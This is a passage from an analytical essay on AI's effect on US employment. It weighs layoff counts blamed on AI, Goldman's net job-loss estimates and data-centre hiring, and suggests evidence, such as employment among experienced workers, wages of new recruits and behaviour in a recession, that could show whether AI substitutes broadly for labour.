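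Counts of layoffs attributed to AI vary widely from month to month. Goldman's economists counted 208,000 corporate layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. US employers lay off about 1.6 million people a month for all reasons. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 cuts attributed to AI in May 2026, the most in any month, and 1,265 in October, the fewest that year.

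These counts are weak evidence either way. They may overstate AI's effect, because a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway rather than admit poor sales. But they may also understate it, because they leave out jobs that companies don't refill, where the Stanford team found the effect. Writers also misread the counts. MIT FutureTech's *Here's a glimmer of hope about AI and jobs* (2025) attributes about 50,000 of the layoffs in October 2025 to AI. If the record for a single month is 38,579, that figure was probably the total for the year so far.

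In April 2026 Goldman economist Elsie Peng estimated that over the past year AI had eliminated about 25,000 jobs a month by replacing people and added about 9,000 by making workers more productive, for a net loss of 16,000 a month, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Math Behind 16,000 Monthly Job Losses*. By June the bank's estimate of the net monthly loss was 11,000. Even at 16,000 a month, the loss over a year would be little more than 0.1% of American employment. Both estimates come from a model, and neither accounts for all of AI's effects on spending and investment.

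Meanwhile, the data centre boom has created jobs. Goldman estimates that construction linked to data centres has added 319,000 more jobs since 2022 than the usual trend would have. That is more than all the layoffs companies have blamed on AI, but the two figures measure different things, and builders leave when a data centre is finished.

In August, Goldman said AI's effect on jobs was limited to a narrow set of industries and workers. In December, the bank's Sarah Dong wrote that the impact had become "increasingly visible in recent months", pointing to marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). Employment has also grown more slowly in industries that use more AI, but the weaker growth may have come first, since a firm with falling sales has a good reason to try AI.

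Layoffs in general remain rare. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that new claims for unemployment benefit averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest in the history of the series. Hiring has also been weak, which is hard on anyone looking for a first job, whatever the cause.

### Evidence that would separate the two cases

Employment among experienced workers would show more clearly than any figure now available whether AI differs from earlier machines. If AI resembles them, employers will still want people with knowledge the software lacks, and the gap will stay among beginners. If AI is a general substitute for labour, the gap should spread to workers in their thirties and forties as the models improve. That spread would be good evidence only if it happened in most exposed occupations at once, because single trades, such as typesetting, have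 lost their experienced workers before.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports Goldman's conclusion that displacement by AI hurts people aged 35 and over most and that displaced workers take about five weeks longer to find a new job. Displaced telephone operators had the same experience a century ago. The research is not quite relevant here because it covers what happens to people after a layoff and does not show whether employers want fewer experienced workers overall.

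The wage-cap argument implies that pay in exposed jobs will fall towards the cost of the AI, even for people who keep their jobs. So far neither the American nor the Danish researchers have found such a fall. But employers seldom cut the base pay of people they already employ, so a fall would show up earlier in the pay of new recruits.

New work matters most to the argument and is the hardest to observe. In Denmark the new tasks that came with chatbots went to people, as the second view predicts, but it is unclear how long people will keep them. Telephone operators kept theirs for decades. A statistical office could ask firms each year what new tasks they have, and ask again two years later whether a person or a program does them, but no official survey does this. If programs had taken over most of the new tasks by then, or had done them from the start, new tasks would no longer make up for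 lost ones.

A recession would test Briggs's theory that companies wait for downturns to cut jobs. Lichtenberg notes that in four recessions since 1980, most recently in 2020, routine jobs' share of American employment fell and stayed down afterwards. Total employment recovered each time because people found other kinds of work. If AI is different, the share of people aged 25 to 54 with a job would stay well below its old level for years after output had recovered. Goldman doesn't forecast a recession for 2027, so this evidence may not be available before Amodei's deadline.
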